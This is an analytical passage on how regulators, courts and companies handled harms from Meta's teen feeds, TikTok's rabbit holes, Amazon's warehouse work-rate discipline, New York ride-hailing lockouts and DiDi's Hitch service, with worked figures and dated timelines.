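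The evidence is probably good enough to say that heavy use harms some teenagers, but it is much weaker on how many are harmed and which feature causes the harm. Sonia Livingstone of the London School of Economics says in *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026) that the evidence for each feature tested alone will be weaker, because the combination is what matters. A court can hold a company liable for the combination, but an engineer who has to correct it needs to know what to change first.

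### What Meta has to change

On 6 August 2026 Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance. He adopted Meta's comparison of itself to a factory that should clean up its pollution but not have to close. He ordered the company to pay $567 million into a fund, including $420 million for treatment. He also limited users under 18 to 90 hours a month and ordered hidden "like" counts, warnings, and restrictions on AI chatbots. Meta may no longer recommend a child's account to an adult, which addresses the problem it had measured in June 2019.

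The state had also asked for limits on autoplay, according to KVIA's *$375 Million landmark verdict against Meta; judge rejects request to postpone trial* (2026). The judge refused to restrict autoplay, endless scroll or algorithmic recommendations in general, because competitors also use them and a ban on Meta alone would put it at a disadvantage. rawveg (2026), in *Meta Pays 567 Million Dollars*, quotes the order as granting "no abatement relief relative to the design and implementation of Meta's algorithms", despite a finding that the platforms' "purpose and effect is to optimize engagement", including in ways that harm teenagers. The order applies only in New Mexico and sets no deadline, and Meta plans to appeal.

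The much broader settlement of 26 August ended a federal trial in Oakland in its second week. *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (Calvert, 2026) reports that the judge approved it. *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (JURIST, 2026) lists 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories as parties, and reports that Texas settled separately for over $1 billion.

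| | New Mexico order | Settlement with 47 states |
|---|---|---|
| Money | $567 million, plus the $375 million penalty | $12.1 billion to $17.1 billion |
| Time limit for under-18s | 90 hours a month | 2 hours a day, with no access from midnight to 6 a.m. |
| Autoplay | No change | Prompts offer to turn it off |
| Ranking | No change, apart from the ban on recommending children's accounts to adults | Teenagers can choose a feed that is not personalised |
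| Timing | No deadline | Protections due within 4 to 6 months |

*AG Campbell reaches landmark settlement with Meta*, from the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, gives the settlement's terms for teenagers, and The Record describes the alternative feed. If Meta keeps to the timetable, the changes will arrive between late December 2026 and late February 2027. Instagram's Teen Accounts already limited who could contact teenagers and what they saw, and let parents set time limits. Under the settlement, a time limit applies by default, and EPIC, a privacy group, says only a parent can raise it. Making the limit a default is a significant change because most people leave default settings alone.

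The settlement also addresses the competition problem that stopped the New Mexico judge. Verdict reports that the daily limit runs for five years, but if Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube accept comparable terms, it becomes 60 minutes per platform and the agreement lasts ten years. That change would halve the allowance for a teenager who uses only Instagram, but wouldn't affect one who splits two hours equally between Instagram and Facebook. About 30% of the settlement money depends on TikTok and YouTube matching the restrictions and making their own payments.

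### A price or a correction

Meta's $4.2 million share of the Los Angeles award equals 11 minutes of its 2025 revenue of $201 billion. The two New Mexico sums equal 41 hours of revenue, and $17.1 billion equals about a month. If Meta lost all of the roughly 2,000 similar suits and owed $4.2 million in each, as in Kaley's, the total would be $8.4 billion. These costs are serious but far below the roughly $200 billion that the states in the Oakland trial had sought. A lawyer quoted by Techopedia called the payment a toll for continuing to run the same machine and noted that Meta's shares rose after the settlement.

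A fixed sum for past harm, whatever its size, costs Meta the same whether a teenager spends one hour or two on Instagram tomorrow. Only the risk of further suits gives the company a financial reason to reduce use, and the settlement removes part of that risk. Some pressure remains because the settlement leaves personal injury and school district claims open, as PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* reports.

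A daily cap limits what the ranking can gain from heavy users but not from light ones. Suppose an aggressive version of the feed keeps one teenager on for 80 minutes a day and a gentler version keeps her on for 50. A two-hour cap affects neither figure, so the aggressive feed still gets Meta an extra 30 minutes of her time. A heavier user might spend 200 minutes a day with the aggressive feed and 130 with the gentler one. Under the cap, both versions stop at 120 minutes, and the aggressive one gains nothing. The cap therefore protects the heaviest users, who are probably most at risk, but Meta still gains as much as before by getting light users to spend more time on the feed, up to the cap.

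The settlement is a partial correction, judged by whether the system would treat the same conduct differently. Teenagers who accept the non-personalised feed get one with a different objective, but those who ignore the prompt keep the old objective for up to two hours. The settlement came almost 92 months after the end of 2018, the year of the internal report on addictive features, and 59 months after the Journal's publication.

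EPIC notes that the states relied heavily on internal research obtained through discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant documents. Without the suits, the public would probably still not know what Meta wrote about teenage ranking in June 2023.

### The European case against TikTok

*Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) explains that Article 34 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks their design creates, and Article 35 requires them to take reasonable and effective measures against those risks. The European Commission can therefore act against a recommender system without an injured plaintiff or proof that the system made a particular child ill.

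In February 2026 the European Commission issued preliminary findings against TikTok's endless scroll, autoplay and highly personalised recommendations. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports the Commission's concern that constantly rewarding users with new videos puts them in "autopilot mode". Findings on the protection of minors followed in July. On 6 November the Commission addressed "rabbit holes", where TikTok shows more and more videos about sadness or weight loss to someone who has already watched some.

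The November findings concern the objective itself. Regulators want TikTok to stop relying on viewing time to recommend videos and to give more weight to users' stated preferences, and they judged the existing "not interested" button ineffective (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*). Officials told Martin (2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*) that this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender and, as far as they knew, the first such enforcement action anywhere.

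TikTok called the November findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it gives users direct control over what they see. It can still respond before a final decision, which could bring a fine of up to 6% of annual revenue. Chan applies that percentage to TikTok's revenue, while Stokel-Walker applies it to the revenue of its parent, ByteDance, which reportedly hoped for up to $186 billion in 2025. Based on ByteDance's figure, the maximum fine would be about $11 billion, in the same range as Meta's settlement.

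Europe has not been faster. The Commission opened its investigation more than two years before the November findings, while New Mexico went from complaint to court order in 32 months. Amnesty International published research on TikTok's depressive rabbit holes in November 2023, three years before the Commission addressed the same subject. Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, argues that real reform needs binding design rules rather than quick fixes for one platform. Such rules would also answer the objection that persuaded Judge Biedscheid, because they would apply to every large platform and put none at a disadvantage.

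## Contested evidence and unchanged pace in Amazon warehouses

Regulators in Washington State, unlike the European Commission in its case against TikTok, had to show that specific jobs in Amazon's warehouses injured people. In 2024 a judge ruled that they hadn't. Amazon's staff had been studying the question since 2020. That year, at the start of the pandemic, the company stopped disciplining slow workers, and injuries fell 40% below their 2019 level. One internal team attributed part of the fall to the pause and asked to continue it. Senior managers refused, and a second team later disputed the link between speed and injuries. By 2024 Amazon was again disciplining workers among the slowest 5%. Four states had passed laws requiring warehouse employers to disclose their quotas, but disclosure alone doesn't slow the work.

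### How co-workers' speed sets the standard

Amazon gives most warehouse jobs a "rate", the number of items a worker should handle in an hour. The most detailed account of these rates is *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024), by the majority staff of the US Senate HELP Committee, which Bernie Sanders chaired. Pickers, who take ordered items out of tall containers that robots bring to them, described targets of up to 450 items an hour. Workers who feed small packages into a heat-sealing machine described a target of 600 an hour, which is one every six seconds, or 5,400 over a ten-hour shift with an hour of breaks.

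The software also times pauses. One worker had to average no more than 13 seconds between scans, and a trip to the toilet or a broken machine counted towards his average. Amazon records "unknown idle time" when a worker has been inactive for 30 minutes in total without a valid reason, and "time off task" when the total passes an hour. In December 2023 a man with 48 idle minutes explained that he had gone to the toilet several times. His manager excused 14 minutes for the trips and gave him a written warning for the other 34.

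Amazon judges speed by comparing each worker's weekly results with those of people doing the same job in the same building. The slowest 5% may face discipline, and repeated discipline ends in dismissal, although Amazon told the committee that few people lose their jobs this way. Suppose a warehouse has 200 pickers, so ten are always in the slowest 5%. If the tenth-slowest picks 240 items an hour, a woman who picks 250 is safe. But if everyone else speeds up by 10%, the tenth-slowest picker reaches 264, and the woman picking 250 falls into the slowest ten without having slowed down. Meituan's riders faced a similar problem when their fast trips shortened later deadlines.

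In 2020 Amazon had a safeguard that made the ranking much milder. It issued automatic write-ups only to people who worked at less than half the expected rate, or below 150 items an hour for a target of 300. Senate staff could not establish whether that limit still applied. Carrie Stone, who worked at a warehouse in Moreno Valley, California, said at a press conference in June 2024 that she had received a write-up for missing her target by 1%, without knowing what the target was (CalMatters, 2024). If she was right, either Amazon had dropped the safeguard or her managers were writing people up in other ways.

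Managers carry out the rest of the loop. In at least several warehouses, junior managers get software prompts to coach the "bottom performers" on every shift, and their superiors want an explanation when a building misses its daily goals. Some workstations also have games that progress faster when people work faster. According to one internal checklist for managers, these games raised productivity by 20% over time.

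Amazon replied to the Senate report that the games are voluntary and not meant to speed anyone up. It also said that its expectations are reasonable because they reflect what the team at each site achieves in a given week. Most people can probably meet expectations set this way, but that is poor evidence that the pace is safe, since a worker can keep up a pace for a week that would injure her back over a year.

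### The pause of March 2020

In early March 2020 Amazon stopped monitoring rates and allowed unlimited unpaid time off. About two weeks later it also paused automatic write-ups. Injuries dropped steeply from mid-March, and Amazon set up Project Soteria to find out why. The team called it the company's first comprehensive causal analysis of injuries. It used more than 4 million data points on about 423,000 workers over 28 weeks, and examined 42 variables, including staffing, customer demand, the weight people lifted, write-ups and earlier injuries.

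Amazon had not planned the pause as an experiment, and it seems to have changed the rules across its network within a few weeks, so no group of warehouses kept the old rules for comparison. The pandemic also changed who came to work, what customers ordered and probably how willing people were to visit a first-aid room. The 40% fall was in the total injury rate, which depends on workers reporting their injuries. A picker who used unpaid leave to rest a sore back might not have been counted.

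The team tried to separate these influences statistically. Injuries were more common where there were more orders, higher work rates and more weight to lift. For an average full-time worker, every 15 extra hours of flexible time off reduced the likelihood of a reported injury by 15%. The team also predicted that cutting the unpaid allowance from 40 hours to 26 would raise reported injuries by 25%. The first estimate implies a rise of only about 16%, so either time off matters more to people who have little of it left, or the estimates are rough.

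In some warehouses, a worker's risk of injury doubled after a first write-up for slowness. The team suspected that stress and fear of dismissal caused the increase. But a worker with a sore shoulder may also slow down, get a write-up and report the injury a week later. The team found that pausing write-ups reduced injuries, which would not have happened if write-ups were only a symptom of existing injuries. That finding depends on how well the team adjusted for everything else that changed in March 2020. Austin Nichols, who belonged to the second Amazon team, testified in 2023 that he was concerned the project had not controlled for confounding factors. He did not accept that the pause had caused any of the fall in injuries.

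Soteria makes it plausible that less monitoring, fewer penalties and more rest together protected workers. It is much weaker evidence about how much of the 40% came from any one of these changes, or from the pandemic itself.

### A safety project with a speed target

The Soteria team asked to keep the pause on write-ups while it continued its research, and to test more flexible time off at some sites. According to its August 2020 report, senior managers turned both ideas down. They wanted proposals that would reduce injuries "without negatively impacting rate/productivity" or late deliveries. The pause was meant to protect people partly by letting them work more slowly, so it was unlikely to meet that condition. Mark Zuckerberg had set a similar condition at Facebook that spring, when he was open to a ranking fix only if it reduced engagement very little.

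The documents Amazon gave the Senate contain no sign that managers doubted the evidence at this point. The managers' stated objection was the effect on productivity, and the criticism of Soteria's methods came two years later.

The team then began to study what it called the "injury-productivity trade-off". Its task had changed from one optimisation problem to another:

- before: choose the policies that minimise injuries
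- after: maximise the rate, as long as injuries stay below a set level

For pickers in robotic warehouses, the team calculated that the rate could rise 21%, from 282 items an hour to 341, without more injuries. To achieve that, Amazon would have had to fill every post, increase unpaid time off by more than 600% and issue far more write-ups, which the same report had linked to injuries. Nothing suggests that Amazon tried this. But the calculation shows a problem with the second version of the task, because any measure that makes work safer leaves room to raise the rate until the benefit is gone.

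Amazon temporarily adopted one milder proposal. In August 2020 the team suggested writing up the slowest 3% instead of 5%, and Amazon used 3% when it resumed speed discipline that October. By September 2024 the threshold was back at 5%. Among the 200 pickers, that raises the number at risk from six to ten. Amazon now says it never used Soteria, which is hard to reconcile with the 3% threshold, although it may have chosen that number for other reasons.

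Another pilot, at a Washington warehouse between April and June 2021, moved pickers to a different job for at least a quarter of their shift. Musculoskeletal injuries, such as back and shoulder strains, fell by half. The average pick rate first dropped from 300 an hour to 260, but by the end it was higher than at the start. The pilot covered only one warehouse for three months, but the result should have interested a company that wanted both safety and speed. Amazon has said publicly that it introduced some form of job rotation, but it gave the committee no evidence connecting that to the pilot.

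### Why faster workers can have fewer injuries

In 2022 the Soteria team again linked speed to injuries and proposed a gap of 10 to 15 seconds before each new container reached a worker. Heather MacDougall, then vice president for workplace health and safety, had already asked Core AI, an internal team of economists, engineers and applied scientists, to audit the project. Core AI analysed Soteria's data from May 2020 to March 2022 and reached the opposite conclusion. It found that people who averaged 250 items an hour had little more than half the injury rate of people who averaged 100. The team suggested that slower workers might be more "frail", meaning more likely to get injured whatever they did.

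Both teams could be right, because they were answering different questions. The numbers below are invented.

| | Items per hour | Injuries per 10,000 shifts | Injuries if pushed to work 20% faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer | 100 | 4 | 5 |
| Experienced worker | 250 | 2 | 2.5 |

The faster worker has half the newcomer's injury rate, as in Core AI's comparison, but speeding up raises the risk for each of them by a quarter. Experience makes people both quicker and safer, so comparing different workers can hide the effect of speed on each one's risk. Someone deciding whether to slow the robots needs to know that effect.

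Core AI's report acknowledged that the team had no data on the rates workers were told to reach, so it could not test whether high targets made people rush. The team also could not follow individuals over time, and it noted that some people might report an injury only after slowing down. A man in Pennsylvania told Senate staff that he could pick 212 items an hour before he hurt his shoulder unloading boxes, and only 55 several months later. If he reported another strain, Core AI's data would show it as an injury to a slow worker.

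A third internal study, by Amazon's Business Intelligence team, provides contrary but inconclusive evidence. The team examined records from January 2017 to April 2022 and found a strong correlation between productivity and injuries in robotic warehouses, but a weak correlation or none in several other kinds of building. An Amazon witness objected that the team had not accounted for how long people had worked there, which is a fair criticism of any such correlation.

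Amazon could have tested this directly with the container gap, by slowing the same people's work and counting injuries. Core AI recommended against the trial, and Amazon dropped it. Cost is an understandable objection, but the trial would soon have produced enough data. For example, Amazon could have slowed the robots at ten warehouses and left ten others alone, with 1,400 workers at each. If 6 in every 100 workers normally had a recordable injury in a year, each group would have about 840 injuries. A 10% reduction would mean 84 fewer injuries in the slower group, about twice the difference that chance typically produces (√(840 + 756) ≈ 40). Accounting for differences between warehouses would require more sites, but Amazon has over 1,000 warehouses in the United States.

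Amazon tested extra safety meetings instead. Workers in their first six months attended one every two weeks rather than every four, and watched short videos about posture, healthy snacks or gratitude. Amazon concluded that these meetings reduced recordable musculoskeletal injuries among new workers. That may be true, but some workers told Senate staff that nobody could lift boxes the way the videos showed and still meet the required work rate.

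### A limit of 1,940 picks

Project Elderwand, another internal study from around 2021, estimated how many times a picker could repeat the same movement before the risk to the lower back became too high. It put the limit at 1,940 items in a ten-hour shift, or about 216 an hour after breaks. Pickers averaged 2,398, and the number exceeded 3,000 a day at some sites. Some workers had a target of 350 an hour, which was 62% above the limit.

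Elderwand's team estimated that the limit would reduce the risk of musculoskeletal injuries by 19.1%. Picks would fall by the same percentage if the average dropped from 2,398 to 1,940, so the team seems to have assumed that risk falls in proportion to repetitions. The team also reported that every additional 100 items raised injury risk by 0.7 to 0.9%. At that rate, removing 458 items would reduce the risk by only 3 or 4%. The smaller figure may also cover other injuries, but the gap is wide enough that 19.1% should count as a rough upper estimate. The limit itself came from a model of the load on the back and is better supported than the predicted benefit.

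To enforce the limit, the team proposed software that would stop assigning work to anyone going too fast. Amazon approved a small preliminary trial to look for disruption to operations. The team warned in its own document that the sample would be too small to measure any effect on injuries. Amazon nevertheless says the result showed that the "intervention was ineffective". An Amazon witness explained in Washington that the software had been unable to enforce the limit for technical reasons. The trial therefore revealed a fault in one tool but did not test whether 1,940 picks are safer than 2,398.

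The company kept a weaker version of the software that suggests a 30-second break for stretching or breathing every hour. By 2021 Amazon had approved it for more than 450 sites, although it had not reduced recordable musculoskeletal injuries, according to an internal document. Managers thus accepted an unproven measure that took half a minute an hour, but rejected or abandoned others that might have slowed the work.

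### Partial documents and injury figures

The Senate report has weaknesses of its own. Staff for the committee's Democratic majority wrote it, and its language is often more accusatory than a researcher's would be. The nearly 500 workers who sent in accounts were volunteers, and injured workers had more reason to respond. Amazon objected that 135 interviews were few compared with its US workforce of more than 800,000. That objection weakens any estimate of how common the bad experiences are, but it doesn't apply to the internal studies, which Amazon's own employees wrote.

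Amazon is largely responsible for the gaps in those studies. It gave the committee 285 documents in 18 months, only eight of which concerned research into speed and injuries. Committee staff learned about Soteria and Elderwand from an Amazon employee's testimony in the Washington case. They never saw the first Soteria recommendations, the emails about them or the data each team used, so outsiders cannot repeat the analyses.

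Amazon's main argument is that its deliveries have become faster while injuries have fallen. Between 2019 and 2023, its US rate of recordable injuries, which need more than basic first aid, fell by 28%. The rate of injuries that caused at least a day of missed work fell by 75%. Amazon attributes the faster deliveries to keeping products closer to customers. If so, delivery speed is weak evidence of how fast people pick and pack, and the argument doesn't weaken the internal studies' findings. The 28% fall is still good for workers, and may be partly due to the changes Amazon lists, such as adjustable-height workstations and software that directs people to pick and stow items between shoulder and mid-thigh height. The 75% fall is harder to interpret, because a company can also reduce missed days by giving injured people lighter work.

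How Amazon's injury record compares with that of other warehouses depends on the benchmark. Senate staff calculated that Amazon's warehouses recorded over 30% more injuries than the industry average in 2023. Amazon prefers the average for warehouses with more than 1,000 employees, because the buildings it includes in that comparison have 1,400 on average. But Amazon runs so many large warehouses that its own injuries probably make up much of that average. KQED's *California Fines Amazon Nearly $6 Million for Breaking Warehouse Worker Safety Rules* reports that the union-backed Strategic Organizing Center found Amazon had 35% of US warehouse workers in 2023 and 53% of the industry's serious injuries. On those figures, a worker at Amazon was about twice as likely to suffer a serious injury as one elsewhere: (53/35) ÷ (47/65) ≈ 2.1.

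### A judge who was not persuaded

Washington's labour department cited Amazon four times in 2021 and 2022 for repetitive work at a fast pace at three warehouses. It classed the last violation as wilful because it had already cited Amazon for similar reasons. Amazon appealed and sued in federal court over having to make safety improvements before the appeal was decided. In March 2023 a federal judge sided with the state, partly because Amazon had failed to tell workers about its appeal, according to GlobeSt (2023).

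In July 2024, after months of testimony, Judge Stephen Pfeifer dismissed all four citations against Amazon in the larger case. According to the Bend Bulletin's *Amazon scores another victory in WA warehouse safety trial* (2024), he found that Amazon had a robust safety programme and that the state had been "unpersuasive" in linking high injury rates to specific jobs. The state's Board of Industrial Insurance Appeals refused to review the decision that October. The department said it would take the case to superior court, where a judge could decide it again on the record of the 2023 trial.

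The judge's ruling is the best evidence on Amazon's side, because he heard witnesses from both parties, while the Senate staff heard mostly from one. Amazon says he also considered Soteria and the testimony against it. But he was deciding whether the state had proved its case about particular jobs at three warehouses, and the state's failure to prove that the pace was dangerous doesn't show that it was safe.

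Federal regulators had also cited Amazon over ergonomic risks, and later withdrew citations under an agreement. Amazon says the agreement contained no claim of wrongdoing over the withdrawn citations and required no new safety controls. Federal law generally lets an employer postpone fixing a hazard while it contests the citation, so a dispute over evidence delays a correction even when the regulator eventually wins. Senate staff recommended a bill that would require employers to fix serious hazards while they contest citations.

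### What a duty to disclose can change

Well before these rulings, in November 2019, Will Evans of the news organisation Reveal published *Behind the Smiles*, an investigation based on Amazon's internal injury records that linked the injuries to the company's drive for speed. In 2021 California passed the first state law on warehouse quotas, which took effect in 2022. According to the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Labor Commissioner Cites Amazon Nearly $6 Million for Violating California’s Warehouse Quotas* (2024), large employers must tell workers in writing how many tasks they have to complete in an hour and what discipline they may face. The law also bans quotas that stop people from taking breaks, using the toilet or following safety rules.

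In May 2024 the state's labour commissioner, Lilia García-Brower, cited two warehouses where Amazon had given no written notice. 404 Media's *California Fines Amazon $6 Million for 59,017 Separate Warehouse Violations* breaks down the total:

- Moreno Valley: 46,697 violations
- Redlands: 12,320 violations
- penalty: 59,017 × $100 = $5,901,700

The violations affected nearly 3,000 workers over about six months, or roughly 20 violations per worker. At its 2023 profit of $36.9 billion, Amazon earned the amount of the penalty about every 84 minutes. Amazon appealed (Fortune, 2024) and repeated that it has no "fixed quotas" because it judges people against the rest of their site. García-Brower answered that such a system was exactly what the law was meant to prevent. Her office points out that the law counts any required speed as a quota if a worker faces discipline for missing it.

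Amazon could comply with the notice rule by posting a quota of 300 items an hour, without lowering it. If workers are ranked, even an honest notice would be incomplete, because nobody knows the speed of the slowest 5% until the week is over. The ban on unsafe quotas could slow the work, but a regulator would have to show that a particular quota stops people from working safely, which is the kind of dispute Washington lost. A missing notice is easy to prove, which may be why the commissioner's case focused on it.

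Disclosure can still help. Safety advocates told KQED that workers hurry partly because they don't know how fast they have to be. A picker who learns that 240 items an hour is enough to avoid discipline can ease off from 300, and if many people did so, the pace workers are ranked against would fall. But she takes a risk by slowing down first, and her manager still has to meet the building's daily goals.

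New York, Oregon and Washington passed similar laws. Washington's, in force since July 2024, goes somewhat further by requiring quotas to allow time for taking breaks, using the toilet and fetching safety equipment, according to the Washington State Department of Labor & Industries' *Another Amazon fulfillment center cited for unsafe conditions*. New York added a second law, on warehouse injuries, in 2024.

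Workers at JFK8, a New York City warehouse with about 6,000 employees, say these laws have changed little. In the Open Society Foundations' *How Union Members Organized to Hold Amazon Accountable*, they accuse Amazon of sidestepping one New York law and ignoring the other. One worker, Wajdy Bzezi, developed a condition in 2024 that locked his fingers and kept him from working for nearly a year and a half. The foundation helps to fund the union's campaign, so its account is partisan. On 6 October 2026 a coalition of labour and community groups asked the state to investigate (Teamsters, *Coalition Demands New York Department of Labor Investigate Amazon Safety Violations*, 2026). The state's labour department opened an inquiry into JFK8 in early November.

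The workers' accounts can't show how the laws have affected injuries overall. Federal injury data list each warehouse separately, so researchers could compare California warehouses before and after 2022 with those in states that had no quota law. Pace is harder for outsiders to study, because Amazon holds the records of how many items workers were told to handle and how many they handled.

### A delay that is still running

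The Reveal investigation is a reasonable choice for the first documented evidence of harm, because it connected injuries with the pace of work.

| Date | Event | Months since the Reveal investigation |
|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | Amazon pauses write-ups for slow work | 4 |
| October 2020 | Write-ups resume for the slowest 3% | 11 |
| By September 2024 | The threshold is back at 5% | 58 |
| November 2026 | New York opens its inquiry into JFK8 | 83 |

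The pause came closest to a correction, because a slow shift that could have led to a write-up in February no longer did in April. The pandemic triggered the pause, which lasted about seven months. The 3% threshold was a small partial correction that Amazon later reversed. By early December 2026, the delay had reached 84 months measured from Reveal and 76 months from the August 2020 Soteria report.

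Disputed evidence explains only part of that time. In 2020 managers refused on productivity grounds to extend the pause, before Core AI had questioned anything. The dispute mattered more from 2022, when it gave Amazon a reason to cancel the container trial and an answer to the Senate. Regulators in the Washington case faced a further difficulty because they had to prove the harm, while Amazon controlled most of the data and could decide which experiments to run.

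## How ride-hailing rules were corrected and then gamed

Amazon paused and resumed its discipline of slow workers voluntarily, but New York City tried to make a correction binding. In February 2019 it set minimum pay for Uber and Lyft drivers with a formula that also covers waiting time. The companies kept the minimum down by locking idle drivers out of their apps. The city closed most of that loophole on 1 August 2025, at least 67 months after the first lockouts. In China, the ride-hailing company DiDi removed some features of its carpooling service after a driver killed a passenger in May 2018. Several drivers said the company had quietly restored them by August, when another driver killed a passenger. Uber tested software in 2018 that scored trips for the risk of sexual assault. It took about four years to introduce the software across the United States, and still dispatched trips with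 high risk scores.

### A formula that pays for waiting

Ride-hailing apps pay by the trip, so a driver earns nothing while waiting for a request or driving to the pickup. A study for the city's regulator, the New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission (2025), found that 85% of drivers for the largest apps earned less than the equivalent of the minimum wage. The commission's remedy starts from a base payment for each trip's miles and minutes. It divides that by the utilization rate, which is the share of drivers' logged-in time that they spend with passengers:

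minimum pay = base pay ÷ utilization rate

If drivers have a passenger half the time, the rate is 50% and a trip with a $10 base pays $20. At 60%, the same trip pays $16.67.

Companies therefore pay less per trip when drivers are busier, as the city intended. The New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Notice of Promulgation* (2025) explains that the main aim was to stop companies from signing up more drivers than they had passengers for. The original study also predicted that companies would promote shared rides. Instead, they kept adding drivers for years, and shared rides fell by about 95%.

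The companies could also raise the rate by cutting the hours drivers spent waiting. Until 2025 the commission calculated the rate for all companies together each January. The formula used 58% for the following year if the previous year's figure was at least 53%, and the actual figure if it was lower. Suppose 100 drivers are logged in at a quiet time and 50 of them have passengers. The table shows what happens if the companies lock out ten of the 50 waiting drivers and every hour of the year looks the same.

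| | Everyone logged in | Ten idle drivers locked out |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers logged in | 100 | 90 |
| Drivers with passengers | 50 | 50 |
| Utilization rate | 50% | 55.6% |
| Rate in the next year's formula | 50% | 58% |
| Minimum pay on a $10 base | $20.00 | $17.24 |

Passengers get the same number of rides in both columns. The ten drivers lose their chance of a fare that day, and all 100 earn less per trip the next year. This is an example of adversarial Goodhart. The rate was a proxy for how little time drivers spent waiting unpaid, and the lockouts raised it by excluding some of that time from the count.

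### The lockouts of 2019 and 2024

The companies first used lockouts in 2019, the year the formula took effect. Jacobin's *Uber and Lyft Found a Loophole to Pay NYC Drivers Less* (2024) dates the second wave to June 2024. Lockouts came without warning and often lasted for hours, so a driver who had rented a car for the week could finish a lunchtime trip and then be unable to take another until the evening.

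The step at 53% helps explain the timing. The commission calculated that the rate was 53.3% in the 12 months to April 2024, the most recent year without lockouts. If the figure for 2024 had fallen to 52.9%, the minimum on a $10 base would have risen from $17.24 to $18.90, or almost 10%. A small cut in logged-in hours could prevent this. Removing 1.9% of them raises a rate of 52% to 53%, as long as drivers would have spent those hours without a passenger.

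Under a deal the city negotiated in the summer of 2024, Uber agreed to phase out lockouts by early September if Lyft kept its own utilization rate high enough, City Limits reported. The condition made sense for Uber because one rate covered the whole industry, and either company could lower it for both. But Lyft could meet the condition by locking out more of its own drivers, and amNewYork reported that the drivers' union called the deal "phony" for that reason. On 4 September, Documented's *Uber Still Locks Drivers Out Of The App Despite NYC Deal* (2024) reported that Uber's lockouts had not stopped.

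The companies had said that lockouts were rare, and nobody outside the companies could check. Bloomberg collected reports from more than 800 drivers over WhatsApp and interviewed 118 of them, according to the Online Journalism Awards' *Crowdsourcing Rideshare Driver Lockouts*. It published its investigation in October 2024. Lung (2024), also at Bloomberg, put the companies' savings in future driver pay at tens if not hundreds of millions of dollars. In a letter relayed by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Lyft replied that it also disliked lockouts and had stopped taking on new drivers the year before. That may be true of Lyft in 2023, but the city's rules never required lockouts.

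Bloomberg's investigation is the most likely trigger for the new rule, which the commission proposed less than three months later, but it probably wasn't the only cause. Drivers had protested all summer, the commission had already threatened tighter regulation, and the city's comptroller, Brad Lander, had asked it for lockout data on 30 September. Lander had sponsored the pay law and was running for mayor, so he had his own reasons to pursue the issue.

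### What the city changed, and what it gave up

The commission voted for the revised rule in June 2025. The formula now uses fixed rates of 53.3% for a trip's minutes and 68.5% for its miles, which the commission changes only through a public rulemaking. A company must give a driver 72 hours' notice before restricting access on a given day. Once a driver logs in, the company must keep the app open to them for 16 hours, with exceptions such as misconduct. Each violation carries a $500 fine, so locking out 1,000 drivers mid-shift could cost $500,000.

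This is a real correction because a lockout no longer automatically lowers next year's pay. Uber objected that 16 hours of access would conflict with the city's limits on driver fatigue, and the commission answered that companies may still log out drivers who reach those limits. Lyft warned that higher pay would raise fares, reduce demand and leave too many drivers competing for trips. The commission replied that it had heard such warnings for almost seven years without seeing enough evidence for them.

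The average trip pays about 5% more than under the 2024 rates. But based on the commission's figures, pay per mile fell by about 9%, from $1.36 to $1.24, while pay per minute rose by about 13%. A trip therefore pays less than before if the car averages more than about 38 miles an hour, as it might on a night drive to the airport.

The fixed rates also weaken the incentive that the formula was supposed to create. If the companies sign up thousands of new drivers and utilization falls to 45%, a $10 base should pay $22.22 to cover the extra waiting, but it will still pay about $18.76 until the commission completes another rulemaking. The old rule would have raised pay automatically the following March. The city replaced an automatic adjustment that companies could manipulate with a manual one that may come late. That was probably the right choice, given what happened in 2024, but drivers now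 depend on how closely the commission watches the companies. To help it monitor them, the commission now requires the companies to report when they shut a driver out, and why.

### Features that came back at DiDi

DiDi launched Hitch in June 2015 to let private drivers take passengers going the same way. Caixin Global's *China's Didi Faces Reckoning* (2018) reports that daily orders fell when the company cut its subsidies. The service's general manager, Huang Jieli, noticed that women were 10% more likely than men to get a ride from the mostly male drivers. In response, she let users see each other's gender and photo and tag each other with descriptions, many about women's looks. DiDi also advertised Hitch with dating themes. The company's objective was more completed orders, which it pursued partly through drivers' sexual interest in passengers.

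In May 2018 a Hitch driver in Zhengzhou killed Li Mingzhu, a flight attendant. DiDi suspended the service, removed the photos and tags, and stopped drivers from accepting passengers of the opposite sex after 10 p.m. These changes reduced the pressure the features had created but left the growth target in place. Several drivers told Caixin that the photos and tags had returned shortly before 24 August, when a driver near Wenzhou raped and killed a 20-year-old passenger named Zhao. If the drivers were right, DiDi reversed its correction within about three months.

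The photos may have had nothing to do with Zhao's death. She got into the car at one in the afternoon, so the night-time rule would not have protected her either. DiDi's handling of complaints is more directly to blame. Another passenger had reported the same driver for harassment the day before, and customer service did not act on it. One of DiDi's contractors said staff entered keywords from each complaint into a database, and details that appeared in only one complaint got little attention. While Zhao was missing, a friend contacted the company seven times and was told that frontline staff had no authority to act. Police waited nearly two hours for information about the driver.

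Caixin Global's *Beijing Blasts Didi After Another Passenger Killed by Driver* (2018) reported that officials summoned DiDi's executives on 26 August and demanded "thorough reform" of Hitch. DiDi closed the service nationwide the next day and removed Huang and the head of customer service. In a public letter, its founder and its president blamed "vanity" and "breathless expansion". They wrote that DiDi would stop measuring success by "scale and growth" and make safety its most important indicator, according to Bloomberg's *China's Didi Apologizes and Vows Changes After Passenger Killing*.

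The letter was a promise, but the closure took effect at once and removed the pressure completely while it lasted. DiDi began restoring Hitch in a few cities in November 2019, about 15 months after the closure. Public anger and the officials' demand arrived within the same three days, so it is hard to say which forced the closure.

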